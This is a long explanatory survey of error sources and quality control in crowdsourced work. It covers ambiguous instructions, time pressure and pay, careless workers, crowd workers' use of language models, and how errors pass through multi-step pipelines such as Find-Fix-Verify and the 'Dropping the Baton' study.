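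Mistakes can easily become shared errors if many workers adopt the same faulty plan. Slips are mostly random, but a bad interface can cause many workers to make the same one. If the "right" and "wrong" buttons swap places halfway through a job, many workers will click the button they didn't intend to. Gadiraju's doctoral thesis, *It's Getting Crowded!* (2017), reports that workers' hardware and software also affect the quality of their work, and that some set-ups work better than others with particular interface designs.

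Workers make errors on some tasks because they have to keep too much in mind. Ponciano and colleagues give the example of choosing the best of several options, which becomes more error-prone as the number of options grows. A requester with eight summaries could run a knockout tournament of seven comparisons, showing two summaries at a time. Each comparison is easier than choosing among all eight, but a single mistake can eliminate the best summary.

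### Unclear instructions

Workers often form the wrong plan because the instructions can be read in more than one way. "Find Philip K. Dick's first novel" could mean the first one he wrote or the first one he published. Requesters may not notice the problem, since they know what they meant and usually see only the answers. Workers may not report it either. Gadiraju observes that workers attempt tasks they only partly understand because they want to protect their income and reputation.

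Bragg, Mausam and Weld (2018), in *Sprout*, describe software that collects workers' points of confusion and helps the requester act on them:

1. The requester writes a first version of the instructions, and workers use it to label a sample of items.
2. The software selects items that may be confusing, for example because workers disagreed about them.
3. Other workers decide whether the instructions allow more than one correct answer for each of these items. If so, they describe the kind of item and suggest a rule for it, such as whether a toy bird counts as a bird. If not, they write a test question with the correct answer and an explanation.
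4. The software groups the items by the workers' descriptions and lists the most common sources of confusion first.
5. The requester decides how workers should label each group, rewrites the instructions and chooses test questions. The software suggests some that resemble the examples in the new instructions.

Sprout then turns the test questions into gated instruction. Only the requester decides the rules, so the software discards workers' suggestions about whether toy birds should count. It also treats an item as ambiguous if several workers call it clear but give different answers. This is useful because people who have misread an instruction seldom know it.

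Eleven students, eight of whom had posted crowd tasks before, tested Sprout as requesters. Each had 18 minutes to improve the instructions for finding pictures of cars, and another 18 for finding websites about travel. Each student used Sprout for one task and structured labelling for the other. In structured labelling, requesters sort items into "yes", "no" and "maybe" groups without help from workers.

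Most of the students preferred Sprout, though about half said they would use both tools in future. Two experts, one of them an author of the paper, then rated the instructions from 1 to 5 by how many kinds of ambiguous item they covered. The experts did not know which tool had produced each set. For the car task, one expert's ratings averaged 4.0 for Sprout and 2.8 for structured labelling, and the other's averaged 3.2 and 2.0. With so few participants, these gaps could be due to chance (p = 0.11 for each expert). The ratings for the travel task showed no difference.

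The study therefore gives good evidence that requesters liked the tool, but weak evidence that it improved their instructions. It did not measure whether workers labelled more accurately. Each student had a different idea of what counted as a car, so there was no common set of correct answers. The students also worked from other people's comments on the original instructions, and never saw whether their changes reduced the confusion.

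*In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) describes a workflow for finding ambiguous cases before labelling begins. It has three stages, called Find, Resolve and Label. Workers first read a draft question, such as "Is there a dog in this image?", and search the web for images that would be hard to label. They give each image a short name, such as "toy dog". The requester then decides how workers should label some of these cases, and the software adds the decisions to the instructions. Workers then start labelling with the updated instructions.

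Workers found cases that the researchers had not thought of. One person submitted a Chihuahua with the name "toy dog", a term also used for small breeds. Another submitted a photograph of a man, which looked like spam until the researchers recognised a television personality known as Dog the Bounty Hunter. Showing workers what others had already found seemed to help them understand the request. Of their 15 submissions, 14 were plausible examples of ambiguity, compared with 9 of 15 from people who worked alone. But the researchers judged only five submissions useful in the first group and four in the second.

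To test the labelling stage, Pradhan and colleagues used three vague questions and gave each one two possible meanings. Nine workers labelled each image under each set of instructions, and the researchers measured accuracy against the intended meaning:

| Question and intended meaning | No examples | Random examples | Images of ambiguous cases | Names of ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog: real dogs only | 75.6% | 83.0% | 88.0% | 91.0% |
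| Dog: also wolves and foxes | 70.1% | 66.4% | 89.5% | 91.0% |
| Fake dog: animals that resemble dogs | 47.8% | 59.0% | 68.5% | 79.0% |
| Fake dog: objects and cartoons | 78.7% | 85.5% | 85.8% | 87.0% |
| Toy dog: small breeds | 69.1% | 78.7% | 89.2% | 91.0% |
| Toy dog: children's toys | 92.9% | 96.0% | 93.5% | 96.9% |

Accuracy averaged 72% without examples, 78% with random examples, 86% with images of ambiguous cases and 89% with the names of those cases. Showing both images and names also averaged 89%. The gains were largest when the requester wanted something workers would not expect. Names may work better than images because a name like "robot dog" covers a whole category, while a picture shows a single case.

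Workers also applied the decisions to cases the instructions did not mention. When the requester wanted dogs, wolves and foxes, workers without examples labelled only 22% of stuffed toys correctly. Accuracy rose to 100% when the instructions included pictures of other ambiguous cases, such as a robot dog marked as "no". Wolves and similar animals remained harder to label. Names raised accuracy on them from 37% to 74%, but workers still had to tell a wolf from a dog.

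These results are close to a best case because the researchers acted as the requester, decided the ambiguous cases, and chose test images with many of them. In an ordinary dataset, perhaps 5% of images would be ambiguous. Raising accuracy on those from 42% to 90% would raise overall accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points. Those errors would still matter, because they tend to be in the same direction.

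Looking for likely problems in advance can catch errors that a search for items with low agreement could easily miss. When the instructions used random examples, 85% of the labels for wolves and similar animals were wrong, so most workers agreed on the wrong answer.

A requester with a small team of specialists can use an older method, in which the annotators label a sample, discuss their disagreements, revise the guidelines and repeat. Pradhan and colleagues describe this as standard practice at the Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces language datasets with trusted annotators. Each person spends more time on this than a crowd worker would on a written notice, but people who expect to work on a project for months can spare the time.

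### Time pressure and pay

Clear instructions do not help a worker who has no time to follow them. An error-time curve shows how the error rate depends on the time allowed. To draw one, a requester gives workers questions with known answers under several time limits, in random order. The software blocks the answer box when the time runs out, and a missing answer counts as an error. The results usually fit an S-shaped curve:

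E(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(t − m)))

Here E(t) is the error rate when workers have t seconds to answer, m is the time at which half the answers are wrong, and k sets how steeply the error rate falls around m. On yes-or-no questions, guessing keeps the error rate near 50% even when workers have almost no time, so the requester first rescales the rates to run from 0 to 1.

Suppose that workers type a one-word description of an image, with m = 2 and k = 3:

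| Seconds allowed | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 2.5 | 18% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 4 | 0.2% |

Rushing does little harm until people approach the minimum time they need, and then accuracy drops sharply. Cutting the time from four seconds to three lowers accuracy by about 5 percentage points, while cutting it from three to two lowers it by 45.

The area under the curve, two seconds in this example, is a single measure of how much time a task needs. If each answer has a minimum time below which it will be wrong, the area equals the average of those times. A hard task can also have a small area, because extra time makes little difference to people who don't know the answer.

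Paying per item encourages people to work faster than the requester would like. A worker who spends two seconds per image rather than three completes 1,800 images an hour instead of 1,200 and earns 50% more. The requester pays for 600 more answers, but only 900 are correct, compared with about 1,140 at the slower pace, and the requester can't tell which ones. Raising the price per image does not remove this incentive, because it also raises the reward for rushing. This may partly explain why, according to Ponciano and colleagues, higher pay attracts more workers to some tasks without necessarily improving quality.

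A requester can use the curve to set a fair price. In the example, workers need about 2.7 seconds to reduce the error rate to 10%, which costs 0.9 cents per image at $12 an hour. Hourly pay would reward slowness instead of speed. Some requesters pay only for answers that match the majority, and Ponciano and colleagues cite an experiment in which this increased the share of correct answers. This payment rule would be a poor choice for the images of wolves, where the majority was wrong.

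Fast work can still be accurate. On the marketplace Clickworker, people with no time limit took 10.9 seconds on average to find a spelling error in a sentence, but 5.5 seconds was enough to get 90% right. A requester who rejected everyone faster than average would lose good workers. However, error-time curves describe people working under an imposed limit, usually on tasks that take seconds. Someone who chooses to hurry through a ten-minute search may take different shortcuts, such as skipping the second source. A requester who has specialists score long documents would have to measure the curve again with limits in minutes.

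### Low effort and honest misunderstanding

Some workers don't try. In HSE's terms, deliberately ignoring the instructions is a violation, not an error. From their answers alone, careless workers can look like careful workers who misunderstood the task.

Suppose three workers each sort 100 emails, half of them junk. The first makes no effort, clicks at random and gets about 50 right. The second tries, but has mixed up the two buttons and gets 5 right. The third also tries, but treats all 20 newsletters as junk when the requester wants to keep them, and gets 80 right.

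*Trustworthy Human Computation* (Kashima, Oyama and colleagues, 2022) describes a real case of reversed labels, in which some people ticked junk mail when the instructions asked for normal mail. The requester can still use such labels if they notice the pattern. When there are only two labels, reversing the answers of someone who is wrong 95% of the time makes them 95% correct. Random clicks can't be recovered this way because they contain no information. To fix the newsletter problem, the requester needs to add a sentence to the instructions, and then the same worker can correct the 20 labels.

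Rejecting a careless worker solves the problem if the replacement makes an effort, but a replacement for someone who misunderstood reads the same instructions and will often misunderstand them in the same way. Pradhan and colleagues showed how large this effect can be. When the requester wanted dogs, wolves and foxes and gave random examples, workers labelled 98.6% of the unambiguous images correctly, but only 41.7% of the ambiguous ones. Workers who were not trying could not have done so well on the unambiguous images.

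A requester could use ambiguous images as gold questions and keep only the workers who passed. This would select people who happened to guess what the requester wanted and turn away many careful workers. Those who failed would lose income, and perhaps their good standing on the marketplace, because of a fault in the instructions.

Gold questions can separate the two problems if the requester includes both obvious and borderline ones. A worker who fails obvious questions is probably not paying attention. One who passes those but fails borderline questions has probably misunderstood a rule or lacks some knowledge. Approval rates, the share of a worker's past submissions that requesters accepted, are less informative. Kashima and colleagues note that requesters can learn little from them about newcomers or unfamiliar tasks. In Doroudi and colleagues' study, untrained workers did badly on the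 search questions despite high approval rates.

The task itself can also lead workers to put in little effort. Ponciano and colleagues cite research in which telling people that their answers would be used to evaluate other workers encouraged them to try harder. Such a message costs almost nothing, so requesters can try it before excluding people.

### Disagreement without error

Two workers can give different answers without either being wrong. Pradhan and colleagues describe a range from questions with a single correct answer to pure matters of opinion, such as a favourite colour. Many crowd tasks fall in between. For example, people who rate quality tend to agree about very good and very bad items but differ over middling ones.

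Difficulty and ambiguity also call for different responses. A difficult image, such as a husky that looks like a wolf, needs a more knowledgeable worker. Expertise can't resolve an ambiguous case, such as whether a cartoon dog counts as a dog, because the answer depends on what the requester wants.

Hidden repeats can reveal a shifting standard, and they also help to separate real differences of view from carelessness. The requester compares how often workers repeat their own earlier answers with how often they agree with each other. If two workers judged by the same standard and were equally likely to waver on each item, they would agree with each other about as often as with their own earlier answers. If they agree with each other much less often, they probably have different standards.

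For yes-or-no questions, the requester can estimate how large the difference is:

S = (B + W − 1) / (2W − 1)

Here W is the share of repeated items on which workers give the same answer as before, B is the share on which the two workers agree, and S is the share on which their settled views match. The formula assumes that both workers have a settled view of every item and depart from it at random, equally often.

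Suppose that two workers agree on 70 of 100 items, and S is the share of items on which they hold the same view. If each repeats 95% of their own answers, S is (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) / (1.90 − 1), or about 0.72, so they hold different views on about 28 items. If each repeats only 70% of their answers, S is (0.70 + 0.70 − 1) / (1.40 − 1), or 1, so inconsistency alone would explain all the disagreement.

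Markiewicz and colleagues' annotators agreed with their own earlier labels only somewhat more than they agreed with one another. Much of the disagreement between annotators may therefore have come from people who could not reproduce their own judgements, although a shift in their standards between rounds would also lower self-agreement.

A stable difference between two workers can still come from a mistake, because a worker who always uses lists arranged by date of writing will repeat the same wrong answers. The requester therefore needs to ask both workers for their reasons, state the relevant rule and show them the items again. If the difference disappears, at least one of them had misunderstood. If both apply the rule sensibly and still disagree, the item has more than one defensible answer, and it would be misleading to record either one as an error.

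The test should work just as well with specialists. They may be more likely than untrained workers to hold settled views, which would make their disagreements more worth keeping.

### Answers from a language model

A worker can also let a language model do the step. This may do no harm or even help if the requester only wants a correct answer, but if the requester wants to know what people think or how they write, the submission is wrong even if it looks good.

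The often-repeated figure that up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI comes from one small experiment, not a survey. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers $1 to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words. They chose this task partly because it is laborious for people and easy for a language model. The 46 summaries they analysed were written by 44 workers around 1 June 2023.

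To detect model-written summaries, the researchers trained a classifier on 128 human summaries from a 2019 study and 320 that they had generated with ChatGPT. It was 99% accurate on test examples. It labelled 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as machine-written at a 50% probability threshold, and 15 (33%) at a 98% threshold. The 95% confidence intervals are wide because the sample was small, running from 31% to 61% and from 20% to 45% respectively.

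The researchers also recorded keystrokes. Five workers typed their whole summary without pasting, and the classifier labelled all five summaries as human-written. This is only weak evidence that it rarely mislabels human writing, since a classifier that mislabelled 40% of human-written summaries would still label all five correctly about 8% of the time. Among 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the original abstract, the stricter setting labelled 10 as machine-written.

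A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated language model use at about 30% on a summarising task when workers had no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use the models and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. The machine-assisted summaries were good but resembled one another. Summaries from workers who were asked not to use a model contained fewer of the essential keywords, so preventing AI use may lower quality.

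The newest measurement is far lower, at 1% of submissions. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) studied Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. They obtained the chat histories of 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched these with records of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. They counted a submission as assisted if ChatGPT had supplied or substantially shaped a response, whether or not the study allowed it. They found 7,100 assisted submissions, and the rate did not rise over the three years.

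In the same group, 68% of workers had used ChatGPT for at least one submission. The two figures are compatible because the average worker had made about 1,750 submissions. The 21 heaviest users, 5% of the group, accounted for 64% of assisted submissions, or more than 200 each. Without them, the rate of assisted submissions would have been 0.4%.

The 1% figure could be too low, because three-quarters of these workers also used other AI services that the researchers could not observe. It could be too high for Prolific as a whole, because the group included only regular ChatGPT users. The researchers used a language model to decide which conversations had helped with a submission. Its decisions showed good but imperfect agreement with human judgements of 100 submissions (kappa = 0.76).

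The task probably explains much of the gap between 1% and 30% or more, since most research studies on Prolific are not summarising exercises. Sehgal and colleagues note that published estimates range from 0% to 35% and often come from single studies. Applying any of these rates to a different kind of task would be unwise.

Requesters rarely noticed or punished AI use. They approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions and 99.7% of the rest, and they paid for all 60 assisted submissions where the instructions clearly prohibited AI. Prolific's optional detector screens only open-ended text, but about half of the assisted submissions included choices, ratings or other short answers. In 55% of assisted submissions, ChatGPT supplied an opinion, preference or other personal response that was supposed to come from the worker.

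A worker who asks a chatbot for answers is different from software that completes a study with no person involved. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a comparison in which 98% of Prolific respondents and 17% of AI agents passed a video-based check. Such a check can show that a person is present, but that person can still ask a chatbot for the next answer.

When several workers paste a question into the same chatbot, they may all submit the same wrong answer, whereas workers who each misread the question on their own may give different answers.

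The rate could be higher than 1% for specialists. Sehgal and colleagues found that assistance was more common in longer and better-paid studies, and specialist work is usually both. It also often involves writing explanations, which is closer to the summarising task than to a short questionnaire. But a specialist with a long contract has more to lose, and an employer who sees months of one person's work is more likely to notice a pattern.

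## How errors pass from one step to the next

In a pipeline, each worker uses the previous worker's output, so an error in one step can cause an error in the next. If the second worker in the *Blade Runner* pipeline names the wrong author, the third can correctly look up that author's first novel and still give the wrong answer. This is an inherited error, one caused by wrong or missing input, so training the third worker would not prevent it.

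### What a chain of steps does to accuracy

Suppose a pipeline has five steps and workers get each one right 90% of the time. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With ten steps, it is about 35%.

A requester can add a reviewer after each step. Reviewers repair some errors but also spoil some correct work, so the accuracy of a step after review is

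p′ = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)c

Here p is the accuracy before review, c is the share of errors the reviewer corrects, and d is the share of correct outputs the reviewer makes wrong.

| | Accuracy of each step | All five steps right |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 90% | 59% |
| Reviewer repairs 60% of errors | 96% | 82% |
| Reviewer repairs 60% of errors and spoils 5% of correct work | 91.5% | 64% |

Spoiling 5% of correct answers matters so much because there are nine times as many correct answers as incorrect ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, this reviewer repairs 60 of the 100 errors and spoils 45 of the 900 correct answers. If workers were right 95% of the time, the reviewer would repair 30 errors and spoil about 48 correct answers, so the review would lower accuracy. Review breaks even when workers are right about 92% of the time. A requester can measure how often reviewers repair or spoil work by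 giving them gold questions, some paired with a right answer and some with a wrong one.

The calculation treats errors as independent, but some items are harder than others at every step. Suppose that workers get each step right for 98% of easy items and 58% of hard ones, and that 80% of the items are easy. Average accuracy per step is still 90%, but 74% of items now get through all five steps without an error, because the errors are concentrated in the hard items. Reviewers' errors can also depend on workers' errors. A reviewer who misreads an ambiguous instruction the same way as the worker will approve the wrong answer, so a reviewer who corrects 60% of slips may correct hardly any of the errors caused by a shared misreading.

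The calculation also assumes that errors are permanent. In the *Blade Runner* pipeline, the first worker might wrongly name *Ubik*, another of Dick's novels, but the second would still name Dick as the author, so the final answer could be right. If each later step turned 20% of wrong inputs into right outputs, the five-step pipeline would succeed 72% of the time.

Finally, the calculation counts each output as right or wrong, but many pipelines pass on a collection, such as a list of relevant documents, which can be partly right. Missing documents and irrelevant ones have different consequences. Workers may also do worse when their input is confusing, so an accuracy of 90% on clean input may not hold inside the pipeline.

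### Five steps to solve a terrorist plot

In *Dropping the Baton*, Li, Manns and colleagues (2019) traced errors through a pipeline of this kind. They asked 325 Mechanical Turk workers to solve a fictional terrorist plot adapted from a training exercise for intelligence analysts. Crowd workers using a similar pipeline had already failed to solve it.

The instructions gave the names of four terrorists, their weapon (C-4 explosive), and the date and hour of the attack. Workers had 15 reports, ten relevant and five deliberately misleading, from which to work out the target. The correct answer was the New York Stock Exchange. The pipeline had five steps:

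1. Three workers rate the relevance of each report, and the software keeps the reports that a majority consider relevant.
2. One worker writes down the important facts from the reports as short sentences, and a second worker corrects the list.
3. Three workers tag each fact with any possible target it mentions and with the known details it relates to. The software then gathers the facts about each location into a profile.
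4. Three workers judge how likely each location is, and the software selects a winner.
5. One worker writes up the case for the winner, and a second worker reviews it.

Li and colleagues compared four versions. In the gold-standard version, every step used correct input prepared from the exercise's answer sheet, so errors could not pass from one step to the next. In the other three, each step after the first used what earlier workers had produced. Workers saw one item at a time in the gold-standard version and in one of the others, three items in another, and all the items in the last. An item was a report, a fact or a location profile.

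In the version with crowd-made input and one item per worker, workers in the first step missed three of the ten relevant reports and accepted two of the five misleading ones. Workers in the second step recovered about half of the 19 key facts. Those in the third produced eight location profiles, three of them from irrelevant reports. In the fourth step, workers chose an apartment in Queens that two of the terrorists had rented under false names. They could not have chosen the Stock Exchange, because workers in the first step had rejected the report that mentioned it. None of the three versions with crowd-made input led to the exact answer.

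### Why workers went wrong

Li and colleagues found five kinds of local error, meaning errors that arise within a step:

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Insufficient context | Workers rejected two relevant reports that called the terrorists by their aliases, because only a different report revealed whose aliases they were. |
| Misinterpretation | A worker wrote that one of the terrorists would pick up a carpet, when in fact he owned the carpet shop and someone else was the customer. |
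| Inattention to background | A worker named the shop's basement as a possible target. The explosives were there only until 26 April, and the instructions dated the attack to 30 April. |
| Failing the task's goal | A worker rejected a report about how the attack might have been funded because it did not reveal the location. The task was to keep any report that related to the known details. |
| Low effort | Workers entered "Available Material" as a location and "good" as their explanation. |

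Training or clearer instructions might prevent misinterpretations and misunderstandings of the goal, which are mistakes in the sense used earlier, not lapses or slips. They would not prevent errors caused by insufficient context. The workers who rejected the reports with aliases judged reasonably from the one report they had. The requester caused these errors by splitting up the material, and experienced analysts could have made them too from the same report alone.

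### Inherited, compounded and accidentally cured errors

Li and colleagues found that three things could happen to an error once it had entered the pipeline. First, later workers could inherit it, as they did with the missing report about the Stock Exchange. The worker who wrote the final story also repeated the misreading of the sentence about the carpet, as did three of the four workers who later wrote new stories from the same material.

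An error could also compound, or lead to further errors. After two misleading reports got through the first step, workers in the next steps extracted facts from them and turned those facts into possible targets. The fourth step then needed 24 workers to judge eight locations, while the gold-standard version needed 15 workers for five. Final writers also compounded errors by linking irrelevant facts to relevant ones because the dates were close.

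Other errors disappeared without anyone trying to correct them, which Li and colleagues call an accidental cure. Some workers in the third step could not connect irrelevant facts to the known details, so those facts dropped out. In the fourth step, workers rated some irrelevant locations as unlikely and recognised that the "carpet" was really the explosives.

Most of these corrections removed information that should not have been there. Li and colleagues say that later steps also made up for some missing information, and there is some evidence for this. For example, workers inferred from the explosives' location in New Jersey that the target was nearby. But workers who have only a list of facts cannot restore the name of a building if the list omits it.

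Early steps should therefore be lenient. Suppose each worker accepts 70% of relevant reports and 30% of irrelevant ones. With ten relevant and five irrelevant reports, keeping those that at least two of three workers accept would retain about 7.8 relevant reports and 1.1 irrelevant ones. Keeping those that at least one worker accepts would retain about 9.7 relevant reports and 3.3 irrelevant ones. The second rule gives later workers more to read but loses far fewer relevant reports. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that passing on more results is worth the extra noise.

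Most workers accepted what they received, even though the instructions said it came from earlier workers. According to Li and colleagues, expert analysts usually go back to the raw material to check whether they agree with what they were given. Experts might therefore pass on fewer errors if they have access to the original documents and enough time to read them.

The comparison between gold-standard and crowd-made input is less reliable than it looks. In the second step, workers with crowd-made input extracted more of the key facts than workers with gold-standard input, even though they had fewer relevant reports. The two groups shared seven relevant reports, and Li and colleagues traced most of the errors on these to the workers themselves. When 38 new workers repeated the step and had to extract at least two facts each, most wrote exactly two, and the overall quality did not improve. Differences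 between the small groups of workers were evidently large enough to hide the effect of better input.

The last step gives clearer evidence. All five stories based on the gold-standard profile were complete and coherent. The original one included all six key facts, while the original story based on the crowd-made profile included only one. These results show that workers could do the last step well with good input, but not that the whole pipeline would have worked if each step had been slightly better.

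### How much each worker should see

Seeing more items at once helped workers make connections, but it also gave them more to do:

| Crowd-made input | One item | Three items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant reports kept, out of 10 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Misleading reports kept, out of 5 | 2 | 1 or 3 | 4 |
| Facts extracted | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Relevant reports ignored when extracting facts | 0 | 3 | 5 |
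| Location profiles | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Chosen target | Apartment in Queens | New York State | Springfield, Virginia |

The paper gives two different numbers for the misleading reports that workers with three items kept. In both versions with more context, workers in the first step kept the report about the Stock Exchange. But nobody in the second step extracted the relevant fact from it, so the answer was lost.

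Workers who saw all 15 reports kept every relevant one, but the extra context may have contributed little to this result. Only three people did the step this way, and two of them gave meaningless explanations for all their ratings. If those two marked almost everything as relevant, the majority vote would have kept almost everything. When each worker saw a single report, only one of 45 gave a meaningless explanation.

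More context could also mislead workers. One worker connected a phone call from the Netherlands with Dutch passports in another report, but the passports were from a different crime.

Li and colleagues conclude that the right amount of context depends on the step:

- To filter reports, workers can handle 3 to 15 short ones at a time. Giving them one at a time produces more careful explanations.
- To extract facts, they need small pieces. Even one 400-word report was too much for many of them, so the researchers suggest splitting this step further.
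- To organise facts into profiles, they can work with 3 to 15 facts at once, but should not have to explain every decision.
- To choose a target, they should see all the candidates together.
- To write the final story, they may not need any more context than the profile.

The advice about choosing a target is based more on workers' reasoning than on their answers. Workers who compared all the locations chose Springfield, which was further from New York than the apartment was. But they used clues such as a Virginia telephone code and eliminated less plausible candidates, which Li and colleagues judged more logical than choosing the terrorists' home address.

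These findings all come from one mystery, and apart from the extra work on the second and last steps, Li and colleagues ran each version only once. Workers needed an approval rate of just 90%, so low-effort errors may be less common elsewhere. Outside events also affected the results when the researchers repeated the last step in June 2019, as three people copied their stories from news articles about the Easter bombings in Sri Lanka. The recommended numbers of reports and facts are therefore rough starting points. A requester with a different job could test one, three and ten items per worker on a sample, and run each version several times.

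### Find–Fix–Verify

Engineers of distributed computer systems plan for errors that testing cannot prevent. They do this partly through damage confinement, which Ponciano and colleagues describe as identifying incorrect outputs and keeping other tasks from using them. Find–Fix–Verify, a well-known design for crowd work, confines damage by assigning each step to several people and passing on only the results that enough of them support.

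Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010), in *Soylent*, developed the design for a word processor that sends text to Mechanical Turk workers for shortening or proofreading. They estimated that about 30% of the results from open-ended tasks like these were poor. Some workers did as little as possible. One corrected a single spelling error in a paragraph full of mistakes. Others did too much, such as the worker who replaced one adjective with a list of ten. The design divides the job into three stages:

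1. In the Find stage, about ten workers each mark at least one passage that needs work. The software keeps passages that at least 20% of them marked.
2. In the Fix stage, three to five workers rewrite each of these passages. They can see the whole paragraph but edit only the passage.
3. In the Verify stage, three to five new workers vote for the best rewrite or reject bad ones. Nobody can vote on their own work.

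Separating the Find step from the Fix step stops workers from choosing the easiest error and ignoring the rest. It also lets the software identify which rewrites address the same problem. Collecting several rewrites of each passage limits the damage one bad worker can do. If 30% of rewrites are bad and errors are independent, three rewrites will all be bad only 2.7% of the time, and five will all be bad 0.2% of the time.

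Mistakes in the Find stage are harder to recover from. When ten workers read a paragraph, at least two must mark an error for it to reach the next stage. An error that each worker has a 30% chance of marking will get through 85% of the time, but one with a 10% chance will get through only 26% of the time. Errors that are hard to notice therefore tend not to reach the workers who could fix them.

The proofreading results fit this pattern. In five texts with 49 errors, workers found 33 and fixed 29, a success rate of 59%. Most of the loss came from errors missed at the start, in the Find stage, as it did in the terrorist plot. The four errors that workers found but did not fix were all in passages that also contained a more noticeable error. Microsoft Word's checker found 15 errors, but they were often different ones, so the software and the workers together found 40.

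Bernstein and colleagues concluded that workers are much better at checking text than at writing it. The proofreading data give this some support, because voters chose a good correction for 88% of the errors found, even though 45% of the different corrections offered were ungrammatical. The shortening data give it less support. Of 126 suggested cuts and rewrites, 37 were ungrammatical. The Verify stage rejected 19 of these but also 15 of the 89 grammatical ones. This raised the share of grammatical suggestions from 71% to 80%, but 26% of the verdicts were wrong, which is close to the 30% error rate for the original work.

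A reviewer who spoiled 17% of good work and repaired only half of the errors would reduce a step's accuracy from 90% to 80%. The Verify stage does less harm because voters choose among several suggestions. If they wrongly reject a good rewrite, the writer can usually pick another or keep the original sentence.

The extra workers make the design fairly expensive. Shortening a paragraph cost $1.41 on average, and a blog post of three paragraphs required 158 workers. The median working time across the three stages was about two minutes, but the median wait for workers to accept the tasks was 18.5 minutes. Vetted specialists would cost much more per stage, so using them in this design makes the most sense when an undetected error would be serious.

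Find–Fix–Verify works less well when one change depends on another. In a technical text, one worker removed a phrase in brackets and another removed the main phrase it explained from the same sentence. Each edit might have been fine alone. Kittur (2015), in a commentary on the research, also notes that quality can suffer when a change affects a large area or several related areas.

### Building on earlier answers or working alone

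Workers can also work iteratively, with each one trying to improve an earlier result. In a parallel process, everyone starts from scratch, and the requester combines the results or picks the best. Little, Chilton and colleagues (2010) compared the two processes on Mechanical Turk with three kinds of task in *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes*.

For the first task, six workers in each process described an image. In the iterative process, other workers voted after each attempt, and the next person received the best description so far. Across 30 images, the final descriptions were rated 7.9 out of 10 on average with the iterative process and 7.4 with the parallel one. The iterative descriptions were also longer, at about 336 characters compared with 241, and the extra length was enough to explain their higher ratings.

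In the second task, workers suggested names for six invented companies. Names from the iterative process had a slightly higher average rating, 6.4 compared with 6.2, but the parallel process produced the best name for four of the six companies. Workers who saw earlier suggestions tended to imitate them. After the first person put "chat" in all five names for an online chat company, the next two people did the same. Little and colleagues suggest that iteration raises the average but reduces variety, which makes an exceptionally good answer less likely. With only six companies, the result about the best names could easily be due to chance.

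The third task shows how later workers can adopt an early error. Sixteen workers in an iterative process and sixteen in a parallel process tried to read a blurred passage. Those in the iterative process saw the latest guess for each word. One passage began "Please do not touch anything in this house." The first few iterative workers guessed a more welcoming message, and by the eighth attempt the text read roughly "Please do ask anything you need." This made enough sense that later workers left it mostly unchanged. After 16 attempts, only 30% of the words were correct, though several people in the parallel process had read almost the entire passage correctly on their own.

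Average accuracy across 12 passages was 65% for the iterative process and 62% for the parallel one, which was not a significant difference. The software may have favoured iteration because it chose the most common guess for each word across all 16 attempts, and counted a guess again each time a worker left it unchanged. Sixteen matching guesses would be strong evidence in the parallel process, but in the iterative process they could come from one person's guess that the next 15 people left alone. With a perfect method for choosing among the guesses, the parallel process would have reached 76% and the iterative process 71%, though this difference was not significant either.

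Little and colleagues suggest that a requester can combine the two processes by starting several separate chains and continuing only the best one, but they did not test this. They also suggest hiding some of the earlier guesses so that new workers have to make their own.

Developers face a similar choice when they link several calls to a language model, feeding each output into the next call. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023), based on an analysis of 107 papers, describes how redundant steps can produce more varied answers from both crowds and language models. But if every step uses the same model, the errors may be less independent than those of different people, which would make simple reliability calculations less trustworthy.

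### When splitting a task is worthwhile

Dividing a task into steps gives each worker an easier job but creates more places for errors. Suppose one person can do the whole task correctly with probability W. Under the simple assumptions above, a pipeline of n steps does better only if workers get each step right with probability greater than W^(1/n).

In Doroudi and colleagues' first experiment, untrained workers who did the whole search task answered 48% of questions correctly. A four-step pipeline would beat this if workers got each step right more than 83% of the time. Workers who had studied worked examples answered 61% correctly, so a pipeline would need more than 88% accuracy at each step to beat them, which makes it harder to justify.

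In *Break It Down* (2015), Cheng, Teevan and colleagues measured the effects of splitting arithmetic, sorting and transcription tasks into smaller ones. The smaller tasks took longer overall, but they improved the results and the workers' experience, and may have made interruptions easier to handle. This is good evidence that splitting can help, but people can add two numbers or compare two photographs without knowing much about the rest of the job. The reports in Li and colleagues' mystery depended on one another, so a worker who saw only one could miss its meaning.

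*Chain Reactions* (Cai, Iqbal and Teevan, 2016) found that people did simple writing tasks faster when the previous task was of the same type. A requester who splits a document into many kinds of small task could therefore lose time if workers have to keep switching between them.

Some items do not fit a fixed pipeline. If the question after the one about *Blade Runner* is about a film with an original screenplay, the first worker has no novel to name. The worker may notice the problem at once but have no way to change the pipeline.

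Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, argue that this is a general limitation of crowdsourcing workflows for complex work. Goals can change as people learn more about a problem, and workers then need to adapt in ways that nobody planned. According to 1Cademy's notes on the research, *Implications for Future Design (How Crowdsourcing Workflows Constrain Complex Work)* (2021), the structure that workflows provide is still important, so designers need to balance it with flexibility.

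The terrorist plot case supports this argument, because some workers recognised that their input was poor and explained what was missing, but the pipeline moved forward anyway. Li and colleagues suggest letting workers report bad input and return it to the previous step, with a limit on the number of returns because workers could otherwise keep revising the same material indefinitely. They also propose that, at the end, someone who understands the whole case look for gaps in the evidence and send specific questions back to earlier steps. They tested neither idea, so it is unclear how often workers would send back good work by mistake.

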